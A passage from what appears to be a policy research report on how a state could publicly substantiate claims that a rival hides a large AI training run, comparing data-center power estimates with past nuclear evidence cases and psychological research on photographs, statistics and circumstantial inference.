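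The inspectors inferred the building's power from its cooling equipment, as Epoch AI does with the fans on a data center. They judged that the pumps on the river could carry away 25 megawatts of heat, enough for a reactor the size of Yongbyon's. Syria said that the building was missile-related and that the pumps supplied a civilian water treatment plant about five kilometers away. But Syria connected the pumps to that plant only after the bombing. Before the bombing, a pipe led from the building back to the river. A missile building would not need 25 megawatts of cooling, so the pumps' capacity was evidence against Syria's explanation.

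A power figure can therefore be good evidence of what a building is used for, provided that the innocent explanation implies a different figure. For a data center it rarely does, because innocent uses can need as much cooling as a training run. The cooling would refute a rival's claim that the building was a warehouse, but the rival would more likely claim that it was a commercial data center.

The IAEA also had less to prove than the White House. Syria had agreed to declare any nuclear facility as soon as it decided to build it, so an undeclared reactor was a violation whatever its purpose. No comparable agreement obliges a state to declare an AI data center, so anyone accusing a state of hiding one would have to prove that it is dangerous as well as that it exists.

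Even with a treaty, the political result was mixed. The agency's board referred Syria to the UN Security Council in June 2011. Chaim Braun of Stanford University reported in Nuclear Engineering International that September that Russia and China had voted against the referral and would probably veto any strong resolution. Among the Arab members, the United Arab Emirates voted for it, while Jordan and Tunisia abstained. Braun accepted that Syria had been building a reactor to produce plutonium, but he thought Syria would have needed several more decades of work before its program could credibly threaten Israel. An expert could therefore accept the first two claims and still doubt that the danger was near.

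Better evidence arrived after Syria's president, Bashar al-Assad, fell in December 2024. The new government let inspectors excavate the site and told them about a hidden store of nuclear material. Liechtenstein (2026), in *Assad-era Syrian reactor was configured for nuclear weapons, IAEA chief says*, reported that they had to tear down walls to reach it. They found about 73 tonnes of natural uranium metal. Most of it was reactor fuel, and the IAEA confirmed that Syria had made its own fuel for the reactor, according to Murphy (2026), in *Syrian nuclear reactor could have been useful for weapons, IAEA chief says*. This settled a question that the officials could not answer when journalists asked it in 2008. The excavation also uncovered cooling equipment consistent with a reactor. Rafael Grossi, the agency's head, said that the work "validates the long-standing evaluation", as quoted by Davenport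 (2026), in *Syria Declares Newly Discovered Nuclear Materials to IAEA*. But nineteen years after the strike, and with the fuel in the agency's custody records, he also said that the old government's intentions "cannot be judged".

### A photograph from inside a data center

Suppose an informant brought out dozens of photographs from the building in the remote province. They would show rows of server racks, and analysts could probably identify the type of chip and estimate the number, which would make the estimate of computing power much firmer. Analysts could also tie the pictures to the site by the same method of matching ducts and windows.

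The photographs still would not show what the chips were computing. The arrangement of the tubes at Al Kibar was evidence of their purpose, because fuel and control rods had to pass through them. A server rack looks the same whether it is training a model or answering users' questions. The closest equivalent to the tube photograph would be a file, such as the training code, a log of the run or an internal message about its purpose. An expert might find such a file more convincing than any photograph. But most of the public could not read it, and a forger could fake one at least as easily as an image.

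### The silo fields

Missile silos come closer to being a weapon that anyone can photograph, but people disputed those pictures too. On June 30, 2021, The Washington Post reported that researchers at the Center for Nonproliferation Studies in California had found more than 100 silos under construction in China. *Satellites and the Changing Politics of Transparency in World Politics* (Müller, 2023) reports that Jeffrey Lewis, a senior analyst at the center, had heard a rumor in Washington that China was greatly expanding its missile force and asked a colleague, Decker Eveleth, to check it. Within six weeks of the Post's report, the Federation of American Scientists had found a second field and an analyst at the US Air Force's Air University had found a third. The federation put the total at about 300 apparent silos.

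On Chinese social media, people claimed that the researchers had mistaken a wind farm for a missile base. The claim was not absurd, since a construction site for either consists of many similar holes spread across a desert. The editor of the *Global Times*, a Communist Party newspaper, called Lewis an "amateur" and urged the government neither to confirm nor to deny the discovery. The government did neither. In January 2022, a senior Chinese arms control official declined to confirm that the silos existed and said that satellite images were a poor basis for estimating the size of the country's arsenal.

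Later images could disprove the wind-farm explanation, because a wind farm must eventually have turbines and anyone could buy an image to look for them. The researchers could also compare the silos with earlier ones at a training site, whose construction they had followed over several years in the Federation of American Scientists' *China's Expanding Missile Training Area*. The Pentagon had concluded from the size of some of those earlier silos that they could not hold an older missile, the DF-5, and might be meant for newer ones. A simple measurement can therefore narrow down a silo's use, but a later image of a data center offers no comparable test of what the building is used for.

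Several groups could also check the discovery with images from different suppliers. Theo Milonopoulos and Erik Lin-Greenberg noted in Good Authority in 2021 that US Strategic Command, which oversees the American nuclear arsenal, all but confirmed the finding on Twitter. It could do so without releasing anything from its own satellites.

In the United States, the debate soon shifted to how dangerous the silos were, which depended partly on how many would hold missiles. According to Milonopoulos and Lin-Greenberg, the nuclear weapons expert James Acton suggested that China might be playing a "shell game", using many silos to hide the true number of missiles and make them harder to target. The commander of US nuclear forces saw a "strategic breakout". The researchers who had found the first two fields suggested that China might fear its missiles would not survive an American attack, and argued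 for arms control. Müller concludes that these researchers gave the American debate new momentum but could not control it, and that China kept building. People also argued about Russia's intentions after seeing images of its troops near Ukraine in early 2022.

A photograph of a silo therefore only partly settles whether the silo is dangerous. But everyone agrees that it is for nuclear missiles, and even the reassuring interpretations are about how a nuclear power might behave in a war. The reassuring interpretation of a data center is that it has an ordinary commercial use, such as running software that its owner sells.

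### Why AI chips are a hard case

The political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe offer a theory of this difference in *Dual Use Deception* (2023), where they ask why states agree to limit some technologies and not others. Almost every technology is dual-use to some degree, so dual use alone cannot explain the pattern. They focus on how easily an outsider can distinguish a technology's military uses from its civilian ones, and on how deeply the technology is integrated into a country's armed forces and civilian economy.

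If military and civilian uses look alike, inspectors need close access to detect cheating. If the technology is also highly integrated, close access exposes a lot of unrelated information, which a rival could exploit. An agreement is hardest to reach when both are true, because an inspection thorough enough to detect a violation could also serve as espionage. Missile silos cause much less trouble because outsiders can recognize them in satellite images and they have no civilian use.

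AI chips are close to the worst case for telling military from civilian use, because the same chip can train a model that finds targets or one that translates text. A large cloud company may also serve banks, hospitals and the army from one campus. Even if measurements inside a data center could distinguish training from inference, they would not show whether the training had a military purpose. To learn what a model was for, an inspector would have to examine the data, the code or the model itself, which are what companies and armies most want to protect.

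Vaynman and Volpe wrote about agreements, but the same two properties affect an accusation. The accuser can't tell the uses apart from outside, and the accused can't easily clear its name. In its 2008 cable, the U.S. State Department argued that if Syria had nothing to hide, it would presumably have invited inspectors, other experts and the news media to Al Kibar. That was reasonable for a bombed building in a desert, but a state accused of running a secret AI project might keep inspectors out of a data center to protect its companies' trade secrets or military work unrelated to superintelligence. Because an innocent state would also have strong reasons to refuse, a refusal would be much weaker evidence than it was in Syria's case.

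### The complex outside Beijing

A picture can establish little even when it shows a military site, where a data center would look more threatening than it would beside a shopping mall. For example, in January 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that China was building a military complex on at least 1,500 acres about 30 kilometers southwest of Beijing. US intelligence believed it would be a wartime command center, according to a summary of the report by AsiaNews (2025). News outlets described it as ten times the size of the Pentagon, although 1,500 acres is about 44 times the 33.8 acres that the Pentagon stands on.

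Satellite images showed deep holes, which analysts interpreted cautiously. Newsmax's *US Intel* (2025) quotes Renny Babiarz, a former US government imagery analyst, as describing "several possible underground facilities linked via possible underground passageways". DefenseMirror's *China Building New Military Command Center* quotes Dennis Wilder, a former head of China analysis at the CIA, as saying that, "if confirmed", the bunker would signal an intent to build an advanced nuclear warfighting capability.

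Joe Webster, a senior fellow at the Atlantic Council think tank in Washington, argues in *Beijing Military City may be top cover for a covert AGI program* that the complex could also hide a data center for training AGI. It has plenty of room, its official purpose would explain the heavy security, and a nearby lake could supply cooling and partly mask the heat. He adds that developers would prefer one huge campus because chips at separate sites lose time exchanging data, although Google trained Gemini across separate sites.

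Webster reports no public evidence of large-scale AI computing at the complex, and calls his review preliminary and non-specialist. He also notes that a government committed to a covert program would try to conceal any evidence, so finding nothing cannot count against his suggestion. The features he lists would suit a command bunker equally well. His picture of excavators at work on the site is not evidence either, since it is captioned as generated by ChatGPT.

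The American analysts who first saw the large building at Al Kibar also did not know what it was for. But they already had several years of intelligence about North Korean nuclear specialists in Syria, and they later obtained pictures of the interior. Webster has a location and a motive. Thermal images of the lake might one day reveal heat from a very large electrical load under the complex, but they would not show what was using the power.

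## Do people trust what they see more than what they must infer?

A photograph of a missile is both a picture and direct evidence of the weapon, so the two advantages are easy to confuse. Evidence of a training run can have one without the other. A satellite photograph of a data center is only circumstantial evidence of the run, while an engineer's written statement that she worked on it is direct evidence without pictures. Psychologists have mostly studied the two advantages separately. Their experiments on inference matter more to a government that has an estimate of a data center's power use, because it can always add a photograph of the building, but its audience will still have to infer the training run.

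### A bus, a statistic and a witness

Legal scholars have long argued about a hypothetical bus accident. Nobody saw which company's bus caused it, but the Blue Bus Company runs 80% of the buses on that road. In a civil trial, the plaintiff usually has to show only that her claim is more likely true than false, and 80% is well above that threshold. Many people still feel that a court should not hold Blue Bus liable just because it runs most of the buses.

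In 1992 the psychologist Gary Wells tested how mock jurors react to two kinds of evidence against a bus company. Some learned that there was an 80% chance that the company was responsible, based, for instance, on its share of the traffic. Others received evidence that pointed to the company and was 80% reliable, such as testimony from a witness who identifies buses correctly four times out of five. According to *Jurors' Use of Naked Statistical Evidence* (Niedermeier, Kerr and Messé, 1999), both groups thought the company about equally likely to be responsible, but jurors given the 80% reliable evidence were more willing to find against it. Psychologists call this the Wells effect, and later experiments with the bus case reproduced it.

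If allied officials react the same way, a government could convince them that there is an 80% chance of a secret training run in the building and still not get the sanctions it wants. Explaining the estimate better would not help, because the officials would already accept it.

Wells proposed that people judge evidence by whether it would have to be wrong if the accused were innocent. If the bus was gray, the witness made a mistake, but the traffic count is still correct. *The Cognitive Psychology of Circumstantial Evidence*, a law review article, offers another explanation, that jurors acquit when they can easily imagine how the accused might be innocent. It notes that jurors tend to undervalue fingerprints and DNA and overvalue eyewitnesses and confessions, although the record of false convictions suggests that fingerprints and DNA are normally more reliable. Both explanations suggest that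 a power estimate may not persuade people. The estimate can be accurate even if the data center is innocent, and anyone who has used a chatbot can imagine a legitimate use for the data center.

### Reluctance without statistics

*Seeing is Believing* (Zamir, Ritov and Teichman, 2014) suggests that the distrust Wells found would extend to a power estimate, even though the estimate comes from the cooling equipment on one particular building and isn't a statistic about a group, like the share of buses on a road. The paper's four experiments tested whether the usual explanations account for people's reluctance to rely on circumstantial evidence: that such evidence is often statistical, that people assign it a low probability, and that direct evidence rules out competing stories more easily. Even when the experiments controlled for all three, participants remained less willing to impose liability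 if they had to infer the disputed fact. The paper calls this an anti-inference bias.

*New Evidence About Circumstantial Evidence* (Zamir, Harlev and Ritov, 2016) describes seven further experiments on when the bias appears. The bias was much smaller when people were deciding whether to grant a benefit rather than impose liability. The severity of the penalty made no detectable difference, and simple attempts to correct the bias did not remove it. The researchers conclude that the reluctance is mainly a conscious moral judgment. On this view, people may consider an inference reliable and still think it is a poor reason to hold somebody liable.

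The result on penalties in the mock cases doesn't support the idea that allies would accept weaker compute evidence if a government asked only for a diplomatic protest and not for sanctions. The result on benefits suggests that a government might do better to present its evidence as a reason to pay for more inspectors than as a reason to punish the rival, though nobody in these experiments had to make that choice.

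If the reluctance is moral, better measurements may also persuade allies less than analysts hope. Epoch AI's estimates of IT power are usually within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. Reducing that to 1.1 would address the concerns of an ally who doubted the estimate, but not those of an ally who accepted it and objected to acting on an inference.

### Would the evidence look the same if the rival were innocent?

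Some philosophers think people are right to be reluctant. In a 2012 paper on statistical evidence, David Enoch, Levi Spectre and Talia Fisher call evidence sensitive if it would probably have been different had the accusation been false. The witness's statement is sensitive because she would probably have said "gray" if the bus had been gray. The Blue Bus Company's market share would have been 80% whichever company's bus caused the accident, so it isn't sensitive.

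They also argue that if courts held Blue Bus liable for every unexplained accident because of its market share, the company would gain little in those cases by driving carefully. Similarly, a state that expected sanctions for any large data center, whatever its use, would have less reason to avoid secret training runs.

The main objection is that courts make more mistakes when they refuse to use good statistics. In a hundred accidents like the bus accident, a court that always found for the Blue Bus Company would be wrong about eighty times, compared with about twenty for a court that always found against it. Shaviro, in *Statistical Probability Evidence and the Appearance of Justice*, argues that concern about injustice should lead the court to find for the plaintiff if 80% is the only reasonable estimate. Krauss (2022), in *Against the Alleged Insufficiency of Statistical Evidence*, examines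 defenses of courts' reluctance to rely on statistics that are based on what a court can know or believe, and argues that statistical evidence can be enough even for a criminal conviction.

Shaviro's argument allows for cases where one kind of mistake is worse than the other. If convicting an innocent person is exactly nineteen times as bad as acquitting a guilty one, a court should require 95% certainty. The general rule is:

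Required probability = harm of a false accusation ÷ (harm of a false accusation + harm of a missed offense)

An ally that thought a missed AI project four times as harmful as a false accusation would need to be only 20% sure the project existed before acting. One that mostly feared a trade war might need to be 80% sure or more. The two allies could agree about the building and what the evidence shows and still reach opposite decisions, and their disagreement would not come from a bias against inference.

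The idea of sensitivity gives a fairly clear answer about the power reading, but the answer depends on which claim the government is making. If there were no data center, there would be no cooling towers to measure, so the reading is sensitive evidence that the facility exists. For the claim about use, the important question is how each piece of evidence would look if the same building served ordinary customers:

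| Evidence | If the building served ordinary customers |
|---|---|
| A power estimate of 130 megawatts | The same |
| 100,000 chips missing from sales records | The same, if the operator had smuggled them in to serve customers |
| A finding that 80% of hidden data centers train large models | The same |
| A pattern of power use typical of training | Probably different |
| A log of the training run | No log, unless somebody had forged one |

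An ally therefore needs no special theory of evidence to be right in refusing to conclude from 130 megawatts that the rival is training a model. The share of buses at least makes one company more likely to be responsible than the other, but the power reading is no better evidence of training than of serving customers.

The reading can still make a secret training run more likely by ruling out other possibilities. Suppose an ally initially thinks the building is equally likely to be a warehouse, a commercial data center or a secret training site. A reading of 130 megawatts rules out the warehouse but fits the other two equally well, so the probability of secret training rises from a third to a half. The ally would be wrong to dismiss the reading entirely because it also fits a commercial data center.

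The defense is weaker when the evidence is circumstantial but sensitive. Suppose analysts could measure how the building's power use changed over time, and that 80% of training sites but only 20% of sites serving customers showed a certain pattern. An ally that started from even odds and saw the pattern should put the probability of training at 80%. The evidence would be as reliable as the witness in the bus case, and it would probably have been different if the rival were innocent. But the ally would still have to infer the training run, and experiments by Zamir and colleagues suggest that many people would hesitate for that reason alone.

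Analysts can't yet take such measurements reliably from outside a data center, so most of the distrust a government would meet today would be reasonable, at least for the claim about how the compute is used. The bias would become a bigger problem if the evidence improved.

### The same number in two forms

People also make mistakes when they try to reason from statistics, giving the evidence either too much weight or too little. Thompson and Schumann (1987), in *Interpretation of Statistical Evidence in Criminal Trials*, gave undergraduates written descriptions of cases in which a suspect shared some characteristic with the criminal, and told them how common that characteristic was. They called the two typical errors the prosecutor's fallacy and the defense attorney's fallacy, after the lawyers who would benefit from them.

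Both errors are possible with data centers. Suppose a country has 500 ordinary data centers and one secret training site, and 2% of the ordinary ones have the same combination of size, security and missing records as the secret one. Ten ordinary sites then match the secret one, so a site with this combination has about a one in eleven chance of being the secret one. The prosecutor's fallacy is to put that chance at 98% because only 2% of ordinary sites match. The defense attorney's fallacy is to conclude that the match means nothing because ten innocent sites also match, even though it has raised the probability from one in 501 to about one in eleven, roughly a 45-fold increase.

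More students made errors that favored the prosecution when Thompson and Schumann gave the statistic as a conditional probability (the chance that an innocent person would match), and more made errors that favored the defense when it was given as a percentage. A government and its rival could therefore publish the same true figure in different forms and mislead the public in opposite directions.

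### Photographs that prove nothing

A photograph can make people more likely to believe a claim even when it contains no evidence for the claim. Newman, Garry and colleagues (2012) tested this in *Nonprobative photographs (or words) inflate truthiness*. They showed 92 psychology students in New Zealand the names of 80 celebrities and gave them three seconds to respond to each. Half of the students judged the claim "This famous person is alive" and the other half judged "This famous person is dead". For half of the names, the students saw a photograph of the celebrity at work. The researchers repeated the test with 48 students in Canada.

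The photographs made students more likely to answer "true", mainly when they did not know the celebrity well. Some students judged the claim that the celebrity was alive and others the claim that the celebrity was dead, and a picture of the person alive and working made both groups more inclined to believe their claim. By a common measure of effect size, which leaves out variation due to the other factors in the experiment, photographs accounted for 5% of the variation in students' tendency to answer "true" in New Zealand and 19% in Canada.

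An experiment with 70 students found a similar result for trivia claims. For example, a photograph of macadamia nuts made people more likely to believe that the nuts belong to the same evolutionary family as peaches. The overall effect was 9%, and it was clearest for difficult claims, which people got right only about half the time. Most of the public would find claims about secret AI training difficult in this sense.

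In another of the experiments, with 54 Canadian students, Newman and colleagues replaced some of the photographs with short descriptions of what was in them, such as the person's hair and occupation. The descriptions raised belief about as much as the photographs did, with a combined effect of 17%, which suggests that pictures have no special power. According to Zhang, Newman and Schwarz (2021), the best-supported explanation is that a photograph makes the claim easier to process, and people mistake this ease for a sign that the claim is true. A vivid paragraph about guards, fences and rows of servers might help a government persuade people in the same way as a satellite image.

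The effect can last for up to two days, according to *The Truthiness of Visual Evidence* (2013), an article for trial lawyers in The Jury Expert. *The effect of nonprobative photographs on truthiness persists over time* (2013) tested this with claims such as "The Mona Lisa has no eyebrows". But Newman reports in *Truthiness and falsiness of trivia claims depend on judgmental contexts* that the effect appeared when the same people saw some claims with photographs and others without, and disappeared when each person saw only one kind. A public that sees one accusation with one satellite image is closer to the second situation, in which the effect disappeared.

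Another well-known result about pictures did not replicate. In 2008 McCabe and Castel reported that students rated the reasoning in a neuroscience article more highly when it included a picture of a brain, but not when it included a bar graph. *On the (Non)Persuasive Power of a Brain Image* (2013), by Michael, Newman, Garry and colleagues, describes ten attempts to repeat the finding with nearly 2,000 people in total. When the researchers combined their data with the original study's, the brain image had little or no influence. Adding a picture because it looks scientific, such as a false-color thermal image of a data center's roof, may therefore do very little for a government's case.

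### What video adds to a transcript

*The (minimal) persuasive advantage of political video over text* (Wittenberg, Tappin and colleagues, 2021) reports two survey experiments with 7,609 Americans, using 72 persuasive political videos. For each message, a participant watched the video, read a detailed transcript or received no message. People who watched the video were more likely than those who read the transcript to believe that the event in it had really happened. Video had a much smaller advantage in changing what people thought about the issue or intended to do. On those measures, the difference between video and text was no larger than the difference between text and no message, and possibly smaller.

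Images should therefore help a government most in showing that a facility exists, which is already the easiest claim to prove. People who watch drone footage of a huge building under construction would probably be more certain that it exists than people who read about it, but they would not necessarily become much more worried or more willing to pay for sanctions.

People can watch the same event and disagree about how dangerous it was. In 2001 a motorist in Georgia, Victor Harris, fled from police who wanted to stop him for speeding. An officer ended the chase by ramming his car, and the crash left Harris quadriplegic. In 2007 the US Supreme Court ruled for the officer. Eight of nine justices held that the police video left no reasonable doubt that Harris had endangered the public, and the court put the video on its website so that people could judge for themselves.

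Kahan, Hoffman and Braman showed the video to about 1,350 Americans for *Whose Eyes Are You Going to Believe?* (2009). Most agreed with the court. About 74% thought Harris was more at fault than the police for the risk to the public, and about 75% thought the danger justified deadly force. But answers varied a lot between groups. On a six-point scale of agreement that deadly force was justified, white participants averaged 4.55 and Black participants 3.51. People with egalitarian views were more sympathetic to Harris than people who favored a more hierarchical society, as were liberals compared with conservatives.

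Kahan and colleagues attribute these differences to people's tendency to see disputed facts in ways that support the groups they belong to. Everyone could see the car, the road and the traffic, but they disagreed about how much risk was acceptable and who was at fault. Similarly, American experts agreed that China was building silos but drew different conclusions about the danger. People could divide over a secret AI project according to their trust in their own government, their view of the rival or their attitude to AI, and images would not necessarily resolve the disagreement.

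The study had no group that read about the chase instead of watching it, so it can't show whether video divides people more or less than words do. *Will Putting Cameras on Police Reduce Polarization?* (2016) describes an experiment in which participants learned about a clash between an officer and a citizen from a video, from the two people's competing accounts, from a neutral report or from the officer's account alone. Participants' earlier attitudes to the police affected their judgments in all four groups, and the size of the effect did not differ significantly between groups. But people who identified strongly with the police became more confident after watching the video. If the same is true of foreign policy, a photograph could leave an audience as divided as a written report would, while making some of its members harder to persuade.

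### Numbers in a graph

Despite the results so far, a government with only numbers may still be able to persuade people. Nyhan and Reifler (2017), in *The roles of information deficits and identity threat*, found that numbers presented in a clear graph can change people's minds, including on politically sensitive subjects. Their three experiments all used line graphs, which suit quantities that change over time.

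The first experiment was part of a survey of 1,000 Americans in October 2008. Some participants saw a graph of insurgent attacks in Iraq, which had fallen sharply after the United States sent more troops the year before. Among supporters of withdrawal, who had most reason to resist good news about the war, an estimated 56% of those who did not see the graph thought that attacks had increased or stayed the same, compared with 33% of those who did. In a second experiment, with about 470 people recruited online in 2011, a graph of job growth under President Obama reduced false beliefs both among people who approved of his economic record and among people who disapproved.

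In the third experiment, about 360 Republicans saw a graph of rising global temperatures, read a paragraph with equivalent information, or received neither. Among those who did not identify strongly with their party, an estimated 49% of the people who received neither said that temperatures had fallen or stayed the same. The graph reduced this to 10%. Among strong Republicans, it reduced the figure from 35% to 12%. The paragraph did not significantly change either group's beliefs.

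But strong Republicans who accepted the temperatures did not necessarily accept the conclusion. Among those who saw neither the graph nor the paragraph, 50% called global warming "just a theory", compared with 48% of those who saw the graph. Among other Republicans, the share fell from 65% to 41%, although the difference between the two groups' reactions was not statistically significant. A government could similarly persuade people that a building's power use had tripled without persuading them that anything dangerous was happening inside.

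The three graphs also had the advantage of showing the disputed quantity itself, such as the number of attacks. A graph of a rival's computing power would show the result of a long chain of estimates. A graph of what analysts had observed, such as the number of cooling units on the roof each month, would be closer to the ones that Nyhan and Reifler tested. It would also show change over time, which they think line graphs convey well. However, the audience would still have to infer the rival's computing power from it.

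### When a weak argument backfires

A power estimate could weaken a government's case, because a weak argument for a claim sometimes makes people believe the claim less. Psychologists call this the weak evidence effect. For example, a juror who hears a prosecutor call a single witness with circumstantial evidence may conclude that the prosecutor has nothing better, and become more confident that the defendant is innocent.

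Barnett, Griffiths and Hawkins (2022), in *A pragmatic account of the weak evidence effect*, tested this explanation with a simple game. Two contestants can see five sticks, each between one and nine inches long, and a judge has to decide whether their average length is more than five inches. One contestant wins if the judge says "longer", and the other wins if the judge says "shorter". Each may show the judge one stick. If the contestant who wants "longer" shows a six-inch stick, it should count slightly in the contestant's favor because it is longer than five inches. But the judge may wonder why the contestant did not show an eight- or nine-inch one.

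The researchers recruited 804 people in the United States, Britain and Canada, of whom 723 completed the task properly. Participants first predicted which stick a contestant would choose to show, then acted as judges. A weak stick backfired only with the roughly two thirds who expected contestants to show their strongest evidence first. Their average belief in the contestant's side fell to 34.7 on a scale where 50 was neutral, while the average for the other third stayed at 50.1.

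Barnett and colleagues describe the judge's reasoning with a version of Bayes' rule:

Belief after the argument ∝ belief before it × chance that the speaker would have chosen this argument if the claim were true

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". The listener does the same calculation for the possibility that the claim is false and compares the two results.

Suppose an ally thinks there is a 50% chance that the building houses a secret training run, and that the accusing government would make its claim either way. If there is a run, the ally expects a 70% chance that the government's spies have found something better than a power estimate, such as a log or a witness. If there is no run, a power estimate is all the government can have. When the government then publishes only a power estimate, the ally's estimate of the chance of a run falls from 50% to about 23%, so the government would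 have done better to say nothing.

A contestant in the stick game has no reason to hide a nine-inch stick, but a government may keep its best evidence secret to protect an informant. If the ally thinks the government would withhold better evidence half the time, the probability falls only to about 39%. If the ally thinks it would always withhold such evidence, the power estimate does not lower the probability. A government that published a weak case would therefore need to convince its audience that it had a real reason to withhold better evidence. People who remember being misled by such assurances may not believe it.

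The effect also depends on what people regard as strong evidence. An audience used to pictures of missiles might hold the lack of a photograph against the government, unless it knows that outsiders can't photograph a training run. Before publishing its estimate, the government could reduce the effect by explaining what outsiders can observe, although the stick game did not test this.

### From mock jurors to foreign ministries

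Most of these experiments had little to do with foreign policy. The photograph studies gave students a few seconds to judge trivia, while a foreign ministry can spend weeks on an accusation and consult its own experts. Newman and colleagues found the clearest effects when people knew little about the subject, so photographs probably sway people skimming headlines more than officials studying a file.

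The inference experiments are more relevant because they test whether people will hold somebody responsible. But mock jurors decide whether to penalize a person or company for something that has already happened, while governments routinely take precautions against things that might happen. Their voters may also have fewer moral objections to acting on suspicion when the accused is a rival state. The reluctance to act on inference could therefore be weaker than it was in the mock trials, though it could be stronger in an ally that the sanctions would also hurt.

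People would have more reasons to distrust a real disclosure than the experiments measured. Mock jurors who are told that a witness is 80% reliable usually have to accept that figure, whereas a foreign audience would first have to decide whether to believe the government's estimate. The rival would also reply with its own experts and an innocent explanation. Both contestants had a turn in the stick game, but the main result comes from people's judgments after the first stick, before they had heard from the other side.

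Nyhan and Reifler's experiment on Iraq shows that ordinary people can accept unwelcome figures about a war. But the participants were Americans judging a war that their own country was fighting, after leading Democrats had begun to accept that the new strategy was working. Survey experiments on commercial satellite images more closely resemble a government's disclosure.

A direct test for compute evidence would be fairly easy to design. Researchers could tell every participant that there is an 80% chance that a rival is secretly training a powerful model, and vary only whether that figure comes from a statistic about similar sites, a pattern in the building's power use or an engineer who worked there. If the groups gave the same probability estimates but differed in their support for sanctions, the Wells effect would extend to AI. Researchers could also show half of each group a photograph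 of the building to measure the picture's effect separately.

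## What happened when governments relied on readings and purchase records?

The United States has accused rivals before using evidence much like a power estimate or a chip count, and four of these accusations had very different outcomes. In 1949 and 2026, it used instrument readings to argue that a rival had set off a nuclear explosion. Such readings resemble the power estimate for a data center, because analysts work back from a physical trace to its cause. In 2002 and 2003, it relied heavily on what Iraq and North Korea had been buying. That evidence resembles a count of missing chips, because analysts know what someone acquired and have to work out why.

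### The first Soviet bomb

On September 3, 1949, an American weather plane flying from Japan to Alaska collected radioactive dust on a paper filter. The Air Force sent up more planes, which found more, and British planes later collected samples. US Navy scientists found radioactive material in rainwater from Alaska.

The chemists who analyzed the filters had to decide whether the dust came from a bomb or from a reactor accident. Both split heavy atoms into radioactive fragments, but a bomb makes its fragments in an instant and a reactor makes them over months. Each kind of fragment decays at a known rate:

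Share remaining = 2^(−days elapsed ÷ half-life)

An isotope's half-life is the time it takes for half of its atoms to decay. Molybdenum-99's half-life is 2.75 days, and barium-140's is about 12.8 days. Eleven days after an explosion, a sixteenth of the molybdenum remains but 55% of the barium. A chemist who knows how much of each an explosion produces can calculate the explosion's date from the ratio between them. If several pairs of fragments give the same date, they probably come from a single explosion. The American samples pointed to late August, and the Soviet Union had exploded its first atomic bomb on August 29.

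The finding was a surprise because the CIA had considered mid-1953 the most likely date for a Soviet bomb. A panel of scientists reviewed the data and agreed with the chemists. The panel included J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had led the laboratory that built the first American bombs. On September 23, President Truman announced that an atomic explosion had occurred in the Soviet Union. People widely believed him, although he did not publish the measurements or the method.

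The Soviet news agency TASS replied two days later that the explosion might have been blasting for construction work. But it also said that the Soviet Union had possessed the atomic weapon since 1947, which left skeptics little reason to defend the innocent explanation. A few people still had doubts, including Truman, who said in January 1953, just after leaving office, that he was not convinced the Soviets had a working bomb, even though they had tested two more by then.

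The dust was much better evidence of a bomb than a power estimate is of a training run, because a reactor accident would have left a different mixture of fragments. Truman also had less to prove than a government exposing an AI project would. His audience knew from Hiroshima what an atomic bomb could do, and he was not asking other governments to impose sanctions based on his announcement.

### The accusation about Lop Nur

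China conducted 45 nuclear tests between 1964 and 1996, many of them at the Lop Nur site in its northwestern desert. It then signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which prohibits nuclear explosions of any size. The treaty has not entered into force, partly because neither China nor the United States has ratified it.

On February 6, 2026, Thomas DiNanno, the US undersecretary of state for arms control, told the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva that China had conducted nuclear explosive tests, including one on June 22, 2020, and was preparing for tests with yields in the hundreds of tons. (A nuclear explosion's yield is the weight of TNT that would release the same energy.) *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations* (Liang, 2026) describes this as the first direct American accusation that China had violated the treaty. The State Department had reported only "concerns"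 in 2019, and in April 2020, two months before the alleged explosion, The Wall Street Journal had written about possible secret tests, according to The Strategist's *Revelations of Chinese nuclear tests mark start of a new era*.

DiNanno said China had hidden its tests by decoupling, which means setting off a bomb in a large underground cavity so that less of its energy passes into the rock. His accusation therefore implied that any signal would be weak. A government that accused a rival of splitting a training run among several small buildings would have the same difficulty, because the evidence would look weak whether the charge was true or false.

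The test-ban organization in Vienna, which runs a worldwide network of monitoring stations, replied the same day. It said the network had detected no event on June 22, 2020, with the characteristics of a nuclear weapon test, and that later, more detailed analysis had not changed that finding.

On February 17, Christopher Yeaw, an assistant secretary of state, released some of the evidence. A seismic station in Kazakhstan, about 720 kilometers from Lop Nur, had recorded an event of magnitude 2.75. According to NPR's *U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test*, Yeaw saw "very little possibility" that it was anything but a single explosion. Ammon News' *US reveals new details of alleged Chinese nuclear test* quotes him saying the data were "entirely not consistent with an earthquake".

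In a second statement, the test-ban organization reported that its network had detected "two very small seismic events, 12 seconds apart" at 9:18 a.m. Greenwich time (CTBTO, 2026). The network can identify nuclear tests of about 500 tons or more. These events were far smaller, so the data alone could not establish their cause with confidence. The second statement was consistent with the first, but anyone who had read only the first could have thought that the instruments had recorded nothing.

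Six days later, Yeaw described the signal more cautiously to the Conference on Disarmament. He called it "a probable explosion", based on comparisons with past explosions and earthquakes, according to an Associated Press report in Newsday.

### From a tremor to a bomb

To establish a treaty violation from the signal, analysts have to show that the signal came from an explosion, that the explosion was nuclear, and that the treaty prohibits that kind of explosion.

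An explosion pushes the ground outward in all directions and produces strong compression waves. In most earthquakes, two masses of rock slide past each other, which produces stronger shear waves. NORSAR, a Norwegian foundation that monitors possible nuclear tests, found the signal independently and saw strong compression waves compared with shear waves, as an explosion would produce. But it warned that natural earthquakes can look similar, especially with only one high-quality station, and that it could not locate the source precisely. In effect, it could "neither confirm nor refute" the American claim. Its head of seismology, Ben Dando, told NPR that he did not see strong conclusive evidence.

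The signal was also tiny for the site. The Chinese tests of 1990 to 1996 had magnitudes between 4.9 and 6.5, according to Dengler (2026) in *Not My Fault*, a newspaper column on earthquakes. Each whole step in magnitude is a tenfold change in ground motion, so even the smallest of those tests shook the ground about 140 times as much as the June 2020 event.

The two events were 12 seconds apart. Law in Action's *Can it Be An Earthquake?*, which quotes an article in the journal *Science*, says that two closely spaced jolts can come from an explosion followed by the collapse of its cavity, or from earthquakes. A cavity should collapse where the explosion made or used it, but the test-ban organization's coordinates for the two events are nearly 60 kilometers apart. Positions for such weak events are rough, so this distance does not rule out a collapse, but the public data don't show that both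 events happened in the same place.

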